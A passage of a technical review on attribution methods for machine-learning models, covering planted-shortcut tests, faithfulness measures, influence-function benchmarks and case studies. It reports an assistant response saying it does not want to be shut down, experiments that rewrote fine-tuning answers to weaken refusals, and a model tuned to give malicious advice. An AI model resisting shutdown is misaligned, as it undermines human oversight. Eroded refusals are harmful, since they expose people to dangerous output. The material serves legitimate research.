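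To find out, they trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, to grade arthritis from X-rays of knees and to recognise dog breeds. For some networks, they added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class, such as children before puberty. They then added the same signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85 percent of these images switched to the class that had carried the signal in training, they counted the network as relying on the signal. For networks trained without an added signal, fewer than 10 percent of images could switch, whichever signal was tested.

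They compared maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, and they treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. In the table, the "ideal map" highlights only the tag, and the ranges cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

| Maps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that uses the tag, on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.65–0.67 | 0.47–0.51 | 0.71–0.79 |
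| Clean network, on tagged images, with the ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.41–0.48 | 0.73–0.77 |
| The two networks with each other, on untagged images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.39–0.42 |

The maps highlight the tag when the network uses it (first row), but they also highlight it when the network ignores it (second row). For the dog photographs, the plain gradient's map was closer to the ideal for the clean network (0.76) than for the one that used the tag (0.71). An engineer who sees a bright tag in such a map therefore learns almost nothing about whether the network depends on it.

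The third row is about the engineer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues reason that if the two networks' maps are similar, nothing will alert the engineer, and they conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown signal. By their own scale, though, values of 0.32 to 0.42 mean the maps are only weakly similar. Their conclusion better fits guided backpropagation, whose values are 0.64 to 0.75.

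It is probably right for the other methods too, but for different reasons. The engineer has only one network, with no clean version to compare it with, and even two clean networks could have rather different maps. Also, no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. If one image in 50 has the tag, an engineer who looks at the maps for 50 random images has about a 64 percent chance of seeing a tagged image, and must then notice the tag and look at the map for the right class. In the paper's user study, participants who didn't know about the signal did not conclusively reject the defective models.

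A blurred background was harder still to detect, and all the methods struggled to show that a network relied on it, even on blurred images. As with the sepia photographs that LIME cannot explain, the difficulty is that an attribution map shows where something is, and a property spread over much of the image has no particular location.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the maps contain more information than people can see. They first showed that the similarity scores are hard to interpret. In a toy example, a perfect explanation method scored 0.991 and one that produced pure noise scored 0.996 on the measure in the table's third row, where lower is better.

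They then replaced the human observer with a classifier. For each of three planted signals, they trained 100 networks that relied on the signal and 100 that didn't, and computed maps with integrated gradients. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds of network apart using maps from 70 of each, then tested it on maps from the remaining 60. Its accuracy was 72 to 83 percent on a dataset of simple flat shapes and about 99 to 100 percent on one of rendered 3D shapes, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On the 3D shapes it did almost as well with images that didn't contain the signal and came from unaffected classes, although nothing in their maps would reveal the signal to a person.

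So a shortcut can leave traces in maps of apparently unrelated images. But the classifier had trained on networks with the same planted signal, so its builders already knew the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues didn't show that a classifier trained on networks that rely on stripes would recognise a network that relies on hospital tags, which is what the engineer would need.

Once the engineer suspects the tag, they can paste it onto other X-rays and count how many predictions change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues checked their own networks. This test is much simpler and needs neither a saliency map nor access to the parameters. The maps are therefore most useful for suggesting what to test. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME in this way to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but snow is easy to see and name. For subtler shortcuts, unremarkable maps are weak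 evidence that the model is sound.

### When methods disagree

An engineer who tries several methods and plans to trust whatever they have in common may find that they often disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. For example, if one method ranks five features A, B, C, D, E and another ranks them C, B, A, E, D, the correlation is 0.5. A bank using these rankings to explain a refusal would give A as the main reason with the first method and C with the second.

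Some disagreement between attribution methods is harmless, because they describe the model in different neighbourhoods or compare the input with different baselines. Agreement doesn't prove that the attributions are accurate. For example, the gradient and occlusion both give zeros for the capped risk score.

### When measures of faithfulness disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that three established measures can each rank a different explanation as the most faithful. Its example is a model with four features, A to D, whose score is 20 when all four are present. Removing A alone lowers the score by 12, B by 3, C by 2 and D by 1.

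The first measure, infidelity, is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict these four drops, so lower is better. Sufficiency is how much of the score is lost when only the two top-ranked features are kept, so lower is again better. Comprehensiveness is how much is lost when those two features are removed, and higher is better because a large loss suggests that the model depends on them. The table gives the results for three explanations, with the best value for each measure in bold.

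| Attributions for A, B, C, D | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The measures disagree because the features interact. C and D can substitute for each other, so removing either one barely lowers the score, but removing both lowers it by 19 of the 20 points. A matters a great deal when the other three features are present, but A and B alone score only 1. The first explanation is perfect for predicting the effect of removing one feature, but the worst of the three for finding a pair the model needs.

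Shanklin and colleagues built the example to make the measures disagree, so it doesn't show how often this happens with real models. They mainly argue that a list of attributions has no fixed meaning. A reader can take it as a prediction about single changes, or as a claim that the top features are enough or that they are necessary, and each measure tests one of these readings. Which measure to use depends on what the explanation is for.

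They apply this to credit refusals. Suppose a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 to an applicant's log odds of default, though neither adds anything alone. A late payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, 2 each, so a refusal letter with two reasons lists the late payment and the inquiries. If the bank has recorded heavy credit use by mistake, correcting that alone would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor, but the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

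Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would correct this letter but make other letters wrong in cases like the capped score. A claim that one method is more faithful than another is therefore incomplete without the measure used and the reason that measure suits the purpose.

### Training a model so that its attributions hold

Julius Adebayo, the first author of both the 2018 and the 2022 tests, is also part of a team at Guide Labs that changes the model instead of the explanation method. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that attributions are unreliable because nothing in ordinary training makes them true. They call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions:

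- Agreement: the scores predict, within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone intervenes on the model or its input, for example by removing a word.
- Validity: the model has met that kind of intervention in training, so its response isn't just a reaction to something unfamiliar.

Gradients can fail on agreement because they describe the effects of tiny changes, while people usually care about large ones. Deleting words from an ordinary language model's input can fail on validity.

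The team's model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters. Most language models learn to predict the next token, but Steerling learns to restore hidden ones. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all of them, with a special mask token, and the model has to predict the originals. The mask token comes to mean "no information here", which makes it a more natural baseline than an all-zero embedding.

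The second change is a concept module just before the output, which divides the model's internal state into about 33,000 labelled concepts, other concepts without labels, and a remainder. The last step is linear, so the contributions of these parts add up exactly to the score for each possible token. If a concept contributes 2 to a token's score, deleting that contribution lowers the score by 2, whatever else is deleted.

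The input tokens don't have this guarantee, because they pass through all the nonlinear layers first. Madsen and colleagues score the tokens with integrated gradients, along a line from the mask token's embedding to the real token's. They describe the points on this line as states the model trained on, but during training each position holds either a mask or a word, never a blend of the two. Replacing a token with the mask would satisfy validity more clearly.

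The published measurements also concern the concept module. They cover whether it detects the right concepts, whether labelled and unlabelled concepts carry separate information, how much of each prediction goes through the module, and whether the concepts point to related words. None of them compares the token scores with the effect of masking the tokens. The share of a prediction that goes through the module includes unlabelled concepts, so a high share doesn't mean people can understand most of the prediction.

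The concept module seems to reduce capability only slightly. The team trained models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module caused a small loss that stayed constant with scale, and the interpretability measurements improved as the models grew. In Steerling-8B, the module accounts for 4 percent of the parameters. The model's average benchmark performance is within about 10 percent of that of open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power for training. That comparison mixes the effect of the design with the effect of less training, so the paired runs are better evidence of how the module affects capability. They don't show whether the loss would stay small in models far larger than 8 billion parameters.

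Developers have to adopt this approach before training starts, so it is of little use for explaining an existing model. It also relies on the developer's good faith. A developer can make a model's attributions misleading while hardly changing its predictions, so attributions alone are not enough to certify an uncooperative developer's model.

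## Controlled tests: does retraining confirm the influential examples?

An influence score is a prediction that can be checked by retraining. If the score implies that removing one past borrower's record would lower an applicant's predicted log odds of default by 0.1, the bank can remove the record, retrain the model and measure the change. A reliable check takes many training runs, so most of the evidence comes from small models and short runs.

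Researchers also mean different things by a correct answer. Some mean the training texts that caused the output, and others mean the texts that state the fact, which can be different texts. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Removing one training text that states this fact may change nothing if thousands of others repeat it. A railway timetable that only mentions Warsaw may still have made the word "Warsaw" more likely.

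*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) divides existing tests in much the same way. Retraining tests measure causal influence by checking whether the scores predict the outputs of models trained on different subsets of the data. Retrieval tests measure whether the top-ranked examples state the fact, by comparing them with examples researchers already know support the answer.

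### Leaving out one example, or a random group

In the simplest retraining test, researchers remove examples one at a time, retrain after each removal, and correlate the predicted changes with the actual ones. *dattri* (2024), a software library with a benchmark, supplies 5,000 such retrained models for each of two small digit classifiers. However, the effect of one example is often smaller than the random variation between training runs.

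Leaving out a group usually has a larger effect. The linear datamodelling score, now the most common measure of accuracy, uses random groups:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out, say, 1 percent of the examples.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on a query.
3. Predict each of these losses by adding up the influence scores of the examples that the subset leaves out.
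4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, and average it over many queries.

A score of 1 means the predicted order is always right, and guessing would give 0. The earlier example, with the training data 1, 2, 3 and 10 and a query at 1, is small enough to test every way of removing two numbers.

| Numbers removed | Predicted change in query's loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
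| 1 and 2 | +3.75 | +10.63 |
| 1 and 3 | +3.00 | +8.00 |
| 2 and 3 | +2.25 | +5.63 |
| 1 and 10 | −2.25 | −3.38 |
| 2 and 10 | −3.00 | −4.00 |
| 3 and 10 | −3.75 | −4.38 |

The predicted order matches the actual order, so the score is 1, even though one actual change is nearly three times the predicted one. A high score therefore supports a ranking of examples, but not an estimate of how much the output would have changed.

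Some benchmarks, including *dattri*, also flip the labels of some training examples and check whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. This shows whether the method helps a developer clean the data, but not whether its scores predict the result of retraining.

### Accuracy on matching tasks

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids random variation between training runs by fixing the starting parameters and the data order, so the same data always produce the same model. The test then measures how this particular model would have behaved if trained on different data, rather than how a newly trained model would behave on average.

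The table gives linear datamodelling scores for three tasks. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, measured the scores in the first column by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 400 times on Wikipedia text. The other columns come from Ilyas and Engstrom, who left out random 1 percent subsets of the training data. On the image task, they compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC, but they give a single figure of 0.25 for existing methods.

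| Method | GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | Small image classifier | Gemma 2B, instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | not tested | not tested |
| EK-FAC influence function | 0.26 | 0.25 | about chance |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | not tested | not tested |
| TRAK | not tested | 0.25 | about chance |

MAGIC's predictions were also close in size to the actual losses, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude. *TRAK* (2023) had reported a much better balance of accuracy and computation than any other method it compared.

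The test suits MAGIC, which differentiates through the exact run that the researchers then repeat. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), which introduced SOURCE, treats the effect of removing an example from one run as noisy, so SOURCE estimates the average effect over different batch orders. Part of the gap between 0.39 and 0.98 may therefore come from this difference in what the methods estimate rather than from poor estimation. A developer deciding whether to buy a dataset for the next model would care more about the average effect.

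For each query, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, so explaining a thousand outputs would take as much as several thousand training runs. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single query on the image classifier, but their running time hardly rises with more queries.

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) questioned influence functions in neural networks before these comparisons were made. Ilyas and Engstrom cite it among the evidence that existing estimates agree only moderately with retraining. The later results suggest that much of the error came from the approximations. MAGIC, which computes the derivative exactly, predicts the effects of small removals very well, at least in fairly short training runs. Its accuracy falls as the researchers remove more data, up to 20 percent in their tests, because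 the effects of individual examples no longer sum to the combined effect.

### Longer runs and higher learning rates

Deng and colleagues measured how the optimiser and the learning rate affect the accuracy of influence predictions. They removed an example from one training step, replayed the rest of the run, and compared the change in loss with two predictions. One came from AdamW-influence, which matches the models' optimiser, and the other from a formula for plain gradient descent. The table shows the rank correlations for the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

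| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Plain gradient descent formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional digit classifier | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Convolutional digit classifier | 0.00001 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Matching the optimiser always helps, but the learning rate can matter even more. Most of the remaining error comes from the linear approximation at each step. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of this error that needs no retraining, and its correlation with the true error was 0.83 to 0.89. A developer could use it to decide which scores to ignore.

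On GPT-2, Liu and colleagues found similar accuracy for AdamW-influence (0.845) and MAGIC (0.833) when they removed single sequences from a short run.

Training from scratch is much harder to analyse. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small language models on equal parts web text and arithmetic. The training problems involved single operations or multiplication followed by addition, while the test problems involved addition followed by multiplication. In a run of 30,518 steps, the quantity that MAGIC carries backwards through training grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step, or by a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run, and about 45 percent of the influence scores overflowed. Limiting the growth produced finite influence scores, but their linear datamodelling scores were 0.17 and 0.22, statistically no better than chance.

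The method worked over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues analysed four stretches of 100 steps for a model with 152 million parameters, ranging from before the model could solve any test problem to when it could solve most of them. The typical score was at least 0.86 in all four and at least 0.99 in three. But on a smaller model, a stretch of 400 steps scored −0.08. The longer stretches also used smaller batches, so it isn't clear how much of the failure was due to length.

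Rankings that were accurate for one training run were almost useless for predicting influence in another. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation between the scores of the same blocks of text never exceeded 0.09. If this holds more widely, "the most influential example" is specific to one training run and may reveal little about what models generally learn from the data. It could still help answer a question about the particular model that refused an applicant.

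Patterns among kinds of data were more stable and recurred across runs. Worked examples and simple arithmetic facts appeared among the most helpful 5 percent of blocks at 2.1 to 2.6 times their share of the data, and were just as common among the most harmful 5 percent.

Lee and colleagues tested which kinds of data the model needed by removing each kind in turn and continuing training. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after they removed the same amount of data at random. Without the simple facts, it solved 126. A kind of data can therefore be essential even though many individual examples of it score as harmful. The worked examples also had the same format as the test, so removing them took away practice with both the format and the arithmetic.

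### Removing a grammatical pattern or a fact

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern. They did the same for facts, using their largest general corpus and a Wikipedia corpus of 4.8 billion tokens. Then they checked whether influence methods could find the removed sentences.

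The grammar tests use pairs of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. For a fact, the model must rank the right answer above all the alternatives in three phrasings. Sindlinger and colleagues kept only the cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, since the removed sentences apparently made the difference in those cases. They ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten contained the grammatical pattern or named both entities in the fact.

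The table shows the results for the largest models. The precision is for the best of three methods: gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC.

| Pattern or fact | Accuracy with the sentences | Accuracy without | Best precision in the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98% | 91% | 86% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 59% | 45% | at most 51% |
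| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86% | 54% | at most 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75% | 50% | 30% |
| Facts, general corpus | 19% | 15% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 21% | 17% | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar did best on facts. Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was consistently the weakest.

Most of the top sentences without the full pattern still had a partial cue. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun, but it may help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. That makes 30 percent a low estimate of how often the method finds useful evidence, though nobody retrained the model without the partial cues to check that they mattered.

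Facts depended less on the removed sentences. Removing them lowered accuracy by only three or four percentage points, leaving 261 usable facts for the Wikipedia model and 52 for the other. Removal also corrected some errors. For example, without "Warsaw" as a competing answer, a model could name Prague as the Czech capital.

For the Wikipedia model, 66 percent of K-FAC's top ten sentences named only one of the two entities in the fact, and 19 percent named both. Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22 percent. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a short text.

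These results are poor if the goal is to find sentences that state the fact, but they are harder to judge if the goal is to find sentences that caused the model to learn it. When an entity was fairly rare, the researchers had also removed sentences that named only that entity. Some of those sentences may have helped the model learn the fact, but the precision measure counts them as misses. Retraining without the whole group shows that the group mattered, but not which sentences in it did.

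The test also gives the influence methods a matching incorrect sentence, while an auditor usually has only the model's output. Using the correct sentence alone made little difference for three of the tests, but it wasn't enough for reflexives or for words like "anymore". Sindlinger and colleagues trained with a single random seed and searched only a sample of the data, so their precision figures could change with another seed or a full search.

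### Keyword search as a rival

BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, giving rarer words more weight. It doesn't use the model. In Sindlinger and colleagues' tests, all of its top ten sentences for reflexives contained the pattern, compared with 30 percent for the best influence method. This is expected because the two test sentences differ only in a word like "himself", and nearly every sentence with that word contains a reflexive. BM25 matched the best influence method on the question pattern and did worse on the other tests.

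The ranking method put BM25 at a disadvantage for facts. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels the word "Paris", so only the country affects the ranking. BM25 did much better when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, in which BM25 beat TrackStar at retrieving text that supports a fact.

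Keyword search is therefore a better first step than an influence method for finding a source for a statement. But BM25, a keyword search method, would rank the texts the same way for a model that had never trained on them, so its success isn't evidence that they caused the model's output. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* makes a similar criticism of methods based on similarity, and adds that they cannot identify harmful examples.

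*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. The methods fall into four groups, based on gradients, the models' internal states, outside text-embedding models, or word overlap. Agreement between the groups was generally low, and the correlations between gradient and embedding methods' rankings were negligible. The study didn't retrain any model without the selected texts, so its results don't show which group identifies influential examples more accurately.

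Even within the gradient group, rankings from an influence function with the Hessian had almost no average correlation with rankings from gradient similarity. But for a given query, a simple classifier could use one method's scores to predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that the methods agree on relative importance. However, their classifier learns one weight per query, which can be negative, so it would also succeed if the two rankings were opposite. Rankings that agree for some queries and are reversed for others could therefore explain both results, and such reversals would be a serious problem for anyone trying to separate helpful examples from harmful ones.

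### Deleting, repeating and rewriting the top examples

The linear datamodelling score is based on removing examples at random, but people who use influence scores usually care about the highest-scoring examples. To test these directly, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens and used MAGIC to score each token by its effect on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top-scoring 10 percent of tokens raised the loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 percent. This is good evidence that the top tokens, as a group, affected the result.

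In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results with EK-FAC. They wanted to change how often four language models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, declined to answer unanswerable questions. For each model, they selected the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples scored as most helpful to this behaviour and the 2.5 percent scored as most harmful. One helpful example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with an answer explaining that she is fictional.

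The researchers retrained each model after deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight. The effects were inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction, and trying other weights didn't help. They then kept the questions but rewrote the answers to either decline or do the opposite. This shifted the models' behaviour in the intended direction, by much more than rewriting random examples did.

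They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests on the 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows its scores on HarmBench, which tests such refusals. Higher scores are better, and the unmodified model scored 0.841.

| Change to the examples | Scored as most helpful | Scored as most harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
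| Rewrite to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the helpful examples lowered the score and doubling that of the harmful ones raised it, the opposite of what was expected, but the differences are small enough to be noise. Rewriting the answers to comply had a large effect, and the effect was larger for influential examples than for random ones. On another refusal test, though, rewriting random examples lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.35, almost as much as rewriting the helpful ones, which lowered it to 0.33. Rewriting the helpful examples to refuse made the model turn down many more harmless requests.

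Several differences could explain why removal worked for Quirke and colleagues but not for Luo and colleagues. MAGIC follows the training run, while EK-FAC uses only an approximation of the curvature at one point. Quirke and colleagues also removed a larger share of the data and measured loss, which can change before the model's answers do.

Luo and colleagues' rewriting results support using influence scores to find candidates for editing, where a developer edits the top-ranked examples and then retrains to see whether the edits work. The results don't confirm the scores as predictions, because the scores estimate the effect of giving the original answer more or less weight, and a rewritten answer has a different gradient.

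## Case studies: what the methods have revealed inside particular models

In a case study, unlike a controlled test, researchers apply an attribution method to a model they don't yet understand and treat the result as a hypothesis. The strength of the case therefore depends mostly on how they check that hypothesis afterwards. Researchers can check a feature attribution in seconds by editing the input and running the model again, and the best-confirmed cases are of this kind. Checking whether a training text was influential requires retraining the model, which researchers did not do in the studies of the largest language models.

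### The horse classifier

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, asked whether two image classifiers with similar scores recognised objects for similar reasons. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of an image statistically and applies a linear formula to the summary. They tested both on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs in 20 categories. The network had higher average precision over all the categories (72.12 percent against 59.99), but the two were almost equal on horses (81.60 percent for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector classifier).

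Layer-wise relevance propagation produced heatmaps that highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but the lower left corner of some photographs for the older classifier. That corner contained a photographer's copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed this when setting up the benchmark. The test photographs came from the same collection, so relying on the tag raised the classifier's score.

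The researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph. The older classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier detected a horse. These edits are convincing evidence that the older classifier relied on the tag, whether or not the heatmaps are accurate in general.

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also had a computer group them by similarity. The horse heatmaps fell into four groups: a horse and rider, a tag in an upright photograph, a tag in a wide one, and hurdles or other riding scenery. The grouping also showed that the deep network had learned to use padding as a shortcut for recognising aeroplanes. The network accepts only square images, so the software had padded the photographs at the edges, and for aeroplanes the padding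 was usually plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

People had already inspected the network's heatmaps for all 20 categories without noticing the padding. Most case studies have no second search like this one, so we can't tell from them how many shortcuts the first search missed or how often a suspicious bright patch was harmless. Measuring those rates requires models with known flaws, and in controlled tests heatmaps were poor at revealing shortcuts that nobody suspected.

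### Chest X-rays

A shortcut is more serious in a medical model. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined models that appeared to detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. Explanation methods indicated that the models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* lists these factors as image borders, annotations and the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. DeGrave and colleagues blame the way developers had collected the data. If the positive and negative X-rays come from different hospitals, for instance, anything that identifies the hospital predicts the diagnosis.

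The models also failed on X-rays from new hospitals. This test doesn't depend on the explanation methods, and it confirms that the models had learned something that didn't carry over to other hospitals. It doesn't identify which marking was responsible. DeGrave and colleagues warn that even good results on outside data can't ensure that a model relies on medically relevant signs, and X-rays from another hospital may well allow the same shortcut.

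*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports saliency maps for one model's correct COVID-19 predictions. The maps highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, but also monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, "possibly" because the model used them as shortcuts. The maps alone can't show whether it did, since a map can highlight an annotation that a model ignores. Painting over the wires and rerunning the model would be a better test.

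### More abstract influences in larger models

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used influence functions (with the EK-FAC approximation) to study whether language models copy passages from their training data or generalise from them. They took responses written by an early AI assistant and, for four models of different sizes, searched at least 10 million training sequences for the ones that most increased the probability of each response. The table gives examples of highly influential texts for the smallest and largest models.

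| Response to explain | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant says it doesn't want to be shut down | A history of bishops in colonial America, which contains the word "existing" | A science-fiction scene in which a crew prepares to leave the computer Hal |
| The assistant refuses to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | A comment about parody, which contains "a race to the bottom" | An article on designing an AI agent's objectives safely |
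| The assistant adds up how many clips someone sold | A legal dispute about clips on a lift cable | A passage that counts and averages friendships |

The texts that most influenced the smallest model share words with the response, while those that most influenced the largest share its subject or method. The difference also appeared when the researchers translated two of the queries into Korean and Turkish. The English texts that had been most influential then had almost no influence in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size. Simple facts were an exception, because even the smallest model's top texts often stated the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues say this study found that surface features drive influence, a summary that fits the small model much better than the large one.

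No single training text had much influence on a response. A score of 0.1 means that adding another copy of the text to the training data should make the whole response about 10 percent more likely. Scores that high were rare in the largest model, and none of the eight queries plotted had a text scoring above 1. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant's typical responses were not copied from a handful of passages. They also checked that their method could detect copying. For six famous passages, such as the Gettysburg Address, the highest-scoring texts always contained the exact words.

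The claim about abstraction has weaker support. Nobody retrained the models without the influential texts, and the evidence is mostly a reader's judgement that a text seems relevant. Hired readers did find most of the top texts relevant. But the researchers usually left out texts whose influence was concentrated in a few words, because these often looked irrelevant. They don't know whether such texts are errors or real influences. They also scored every model on responses that a larger, fine-tuned assistant had written. The smallest model might never have produced the refusal to be shut down. If so, its word matches reveal little about how it writes its own text.

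The shutdown response matters for safety because it could come from imitation or from planning. Most of the influential texts for the largest model were science fiction about lifelike machines, which often wanted to survive, and none involved complex plans. Grosse and colleagues treat this as weak evidence against planning. A general ability to plan might come from a huge number of texts, each with too little influence to rank near the top.

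### Word order

Grosse and colleagues noticed that the influential training texts for "The first President of the United States was George Washington" nearly always mentioned the office before the name. To test this, they invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and computed the influence of different ways of stating it. Rewording the sentence made little difference as long as the name came last. If the name came first, the influence dropped sharply, and deleting the rest of the sentence lowered it no further, so the remaining influence apparently came from the name alone.

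The researchers suggest that a transformer represents the words it has read in its lower layers and prepares the words it predicts in its upper layers. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" would therefore change different parameters from those needed to produce the name. But influence functions only describe small changes around the finished model, and they acknowledged that full training might still teach a model to reverse facts.

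A training experiment published the following month addressed this doubt. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts about celebrities. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), the name always came first in some facts, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description always came first in others. When a prompt reversed the order, the correct answer was no more likely than a random alternative.

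This pattern has the best independent confirmation of those Grosse and colleagues found, although the confirmation comes from fine-tuning and not from the original training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, found that the reversal curse persists even in models trained on trillions of tokens. They greatly reduced it by also training on reversed text in which names stayed intact, so the failure depends on how developers present the data.

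### Facts and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same influence method to investigate whether language models solve mathematical problems by retrieving answers they have seen or by applying a general procedure. The researchers studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they wrote 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or simple equations. They then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each response.

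For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one, which was asked more obscure questions. Some of the documents containing answers were in Spanish or Portuguese. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero, and the influential documents usually showed how to do a similar calculation. For each of the 20 slope questions, the larger model's top 100 included a document that explained the method in code or mathematics.

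A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, which used different numbers. The questions' similar appearance could have explained this, so the researchers repeated the analysis with similar-looking questions that required no reasoning, and the correlation mostly disappeared. They also checked whether the arithmetic answers were missing from the 5 million documents. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500, but a complete answer for only one.

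This is fairly good evidence that the models used procedures, but it doesn't rule out memorised arithmetic. Steps such as 7 − 4 = 3 appear so often in training data that each copy might have little influence even if the models had memorised the result. Ruis and colleagues also raise the possibility that the models rely on rare documents outside the sample, but they consider this unlikely for such simple sums.

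In a retraining check limited to fine-tuning data, removing the most influential examples lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than removing random ones did. Lee and colleagues provide more direct evidence about procedures, from an experiment in which they removed worked examples from a small model's training data.

### Asking about a concept

An influence score concerns one particular response, so a developer who wants to know why a model gives malicious advice may get training texts that match only incidental details of that response. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a fine-tuned model answers a question about revenge by recommending an illegal weapon, and also mentions identity checks and free-speech law. Grouped by theme, the training examples that ordinary influence functions identified as influential were about legal terms,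 tax relief and food.

Their alternative replaces the response with something inside the model. They choose a direction v in the internal values of one layer, such that movement along v goes with a trait like malice, and compute

∇(v·a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

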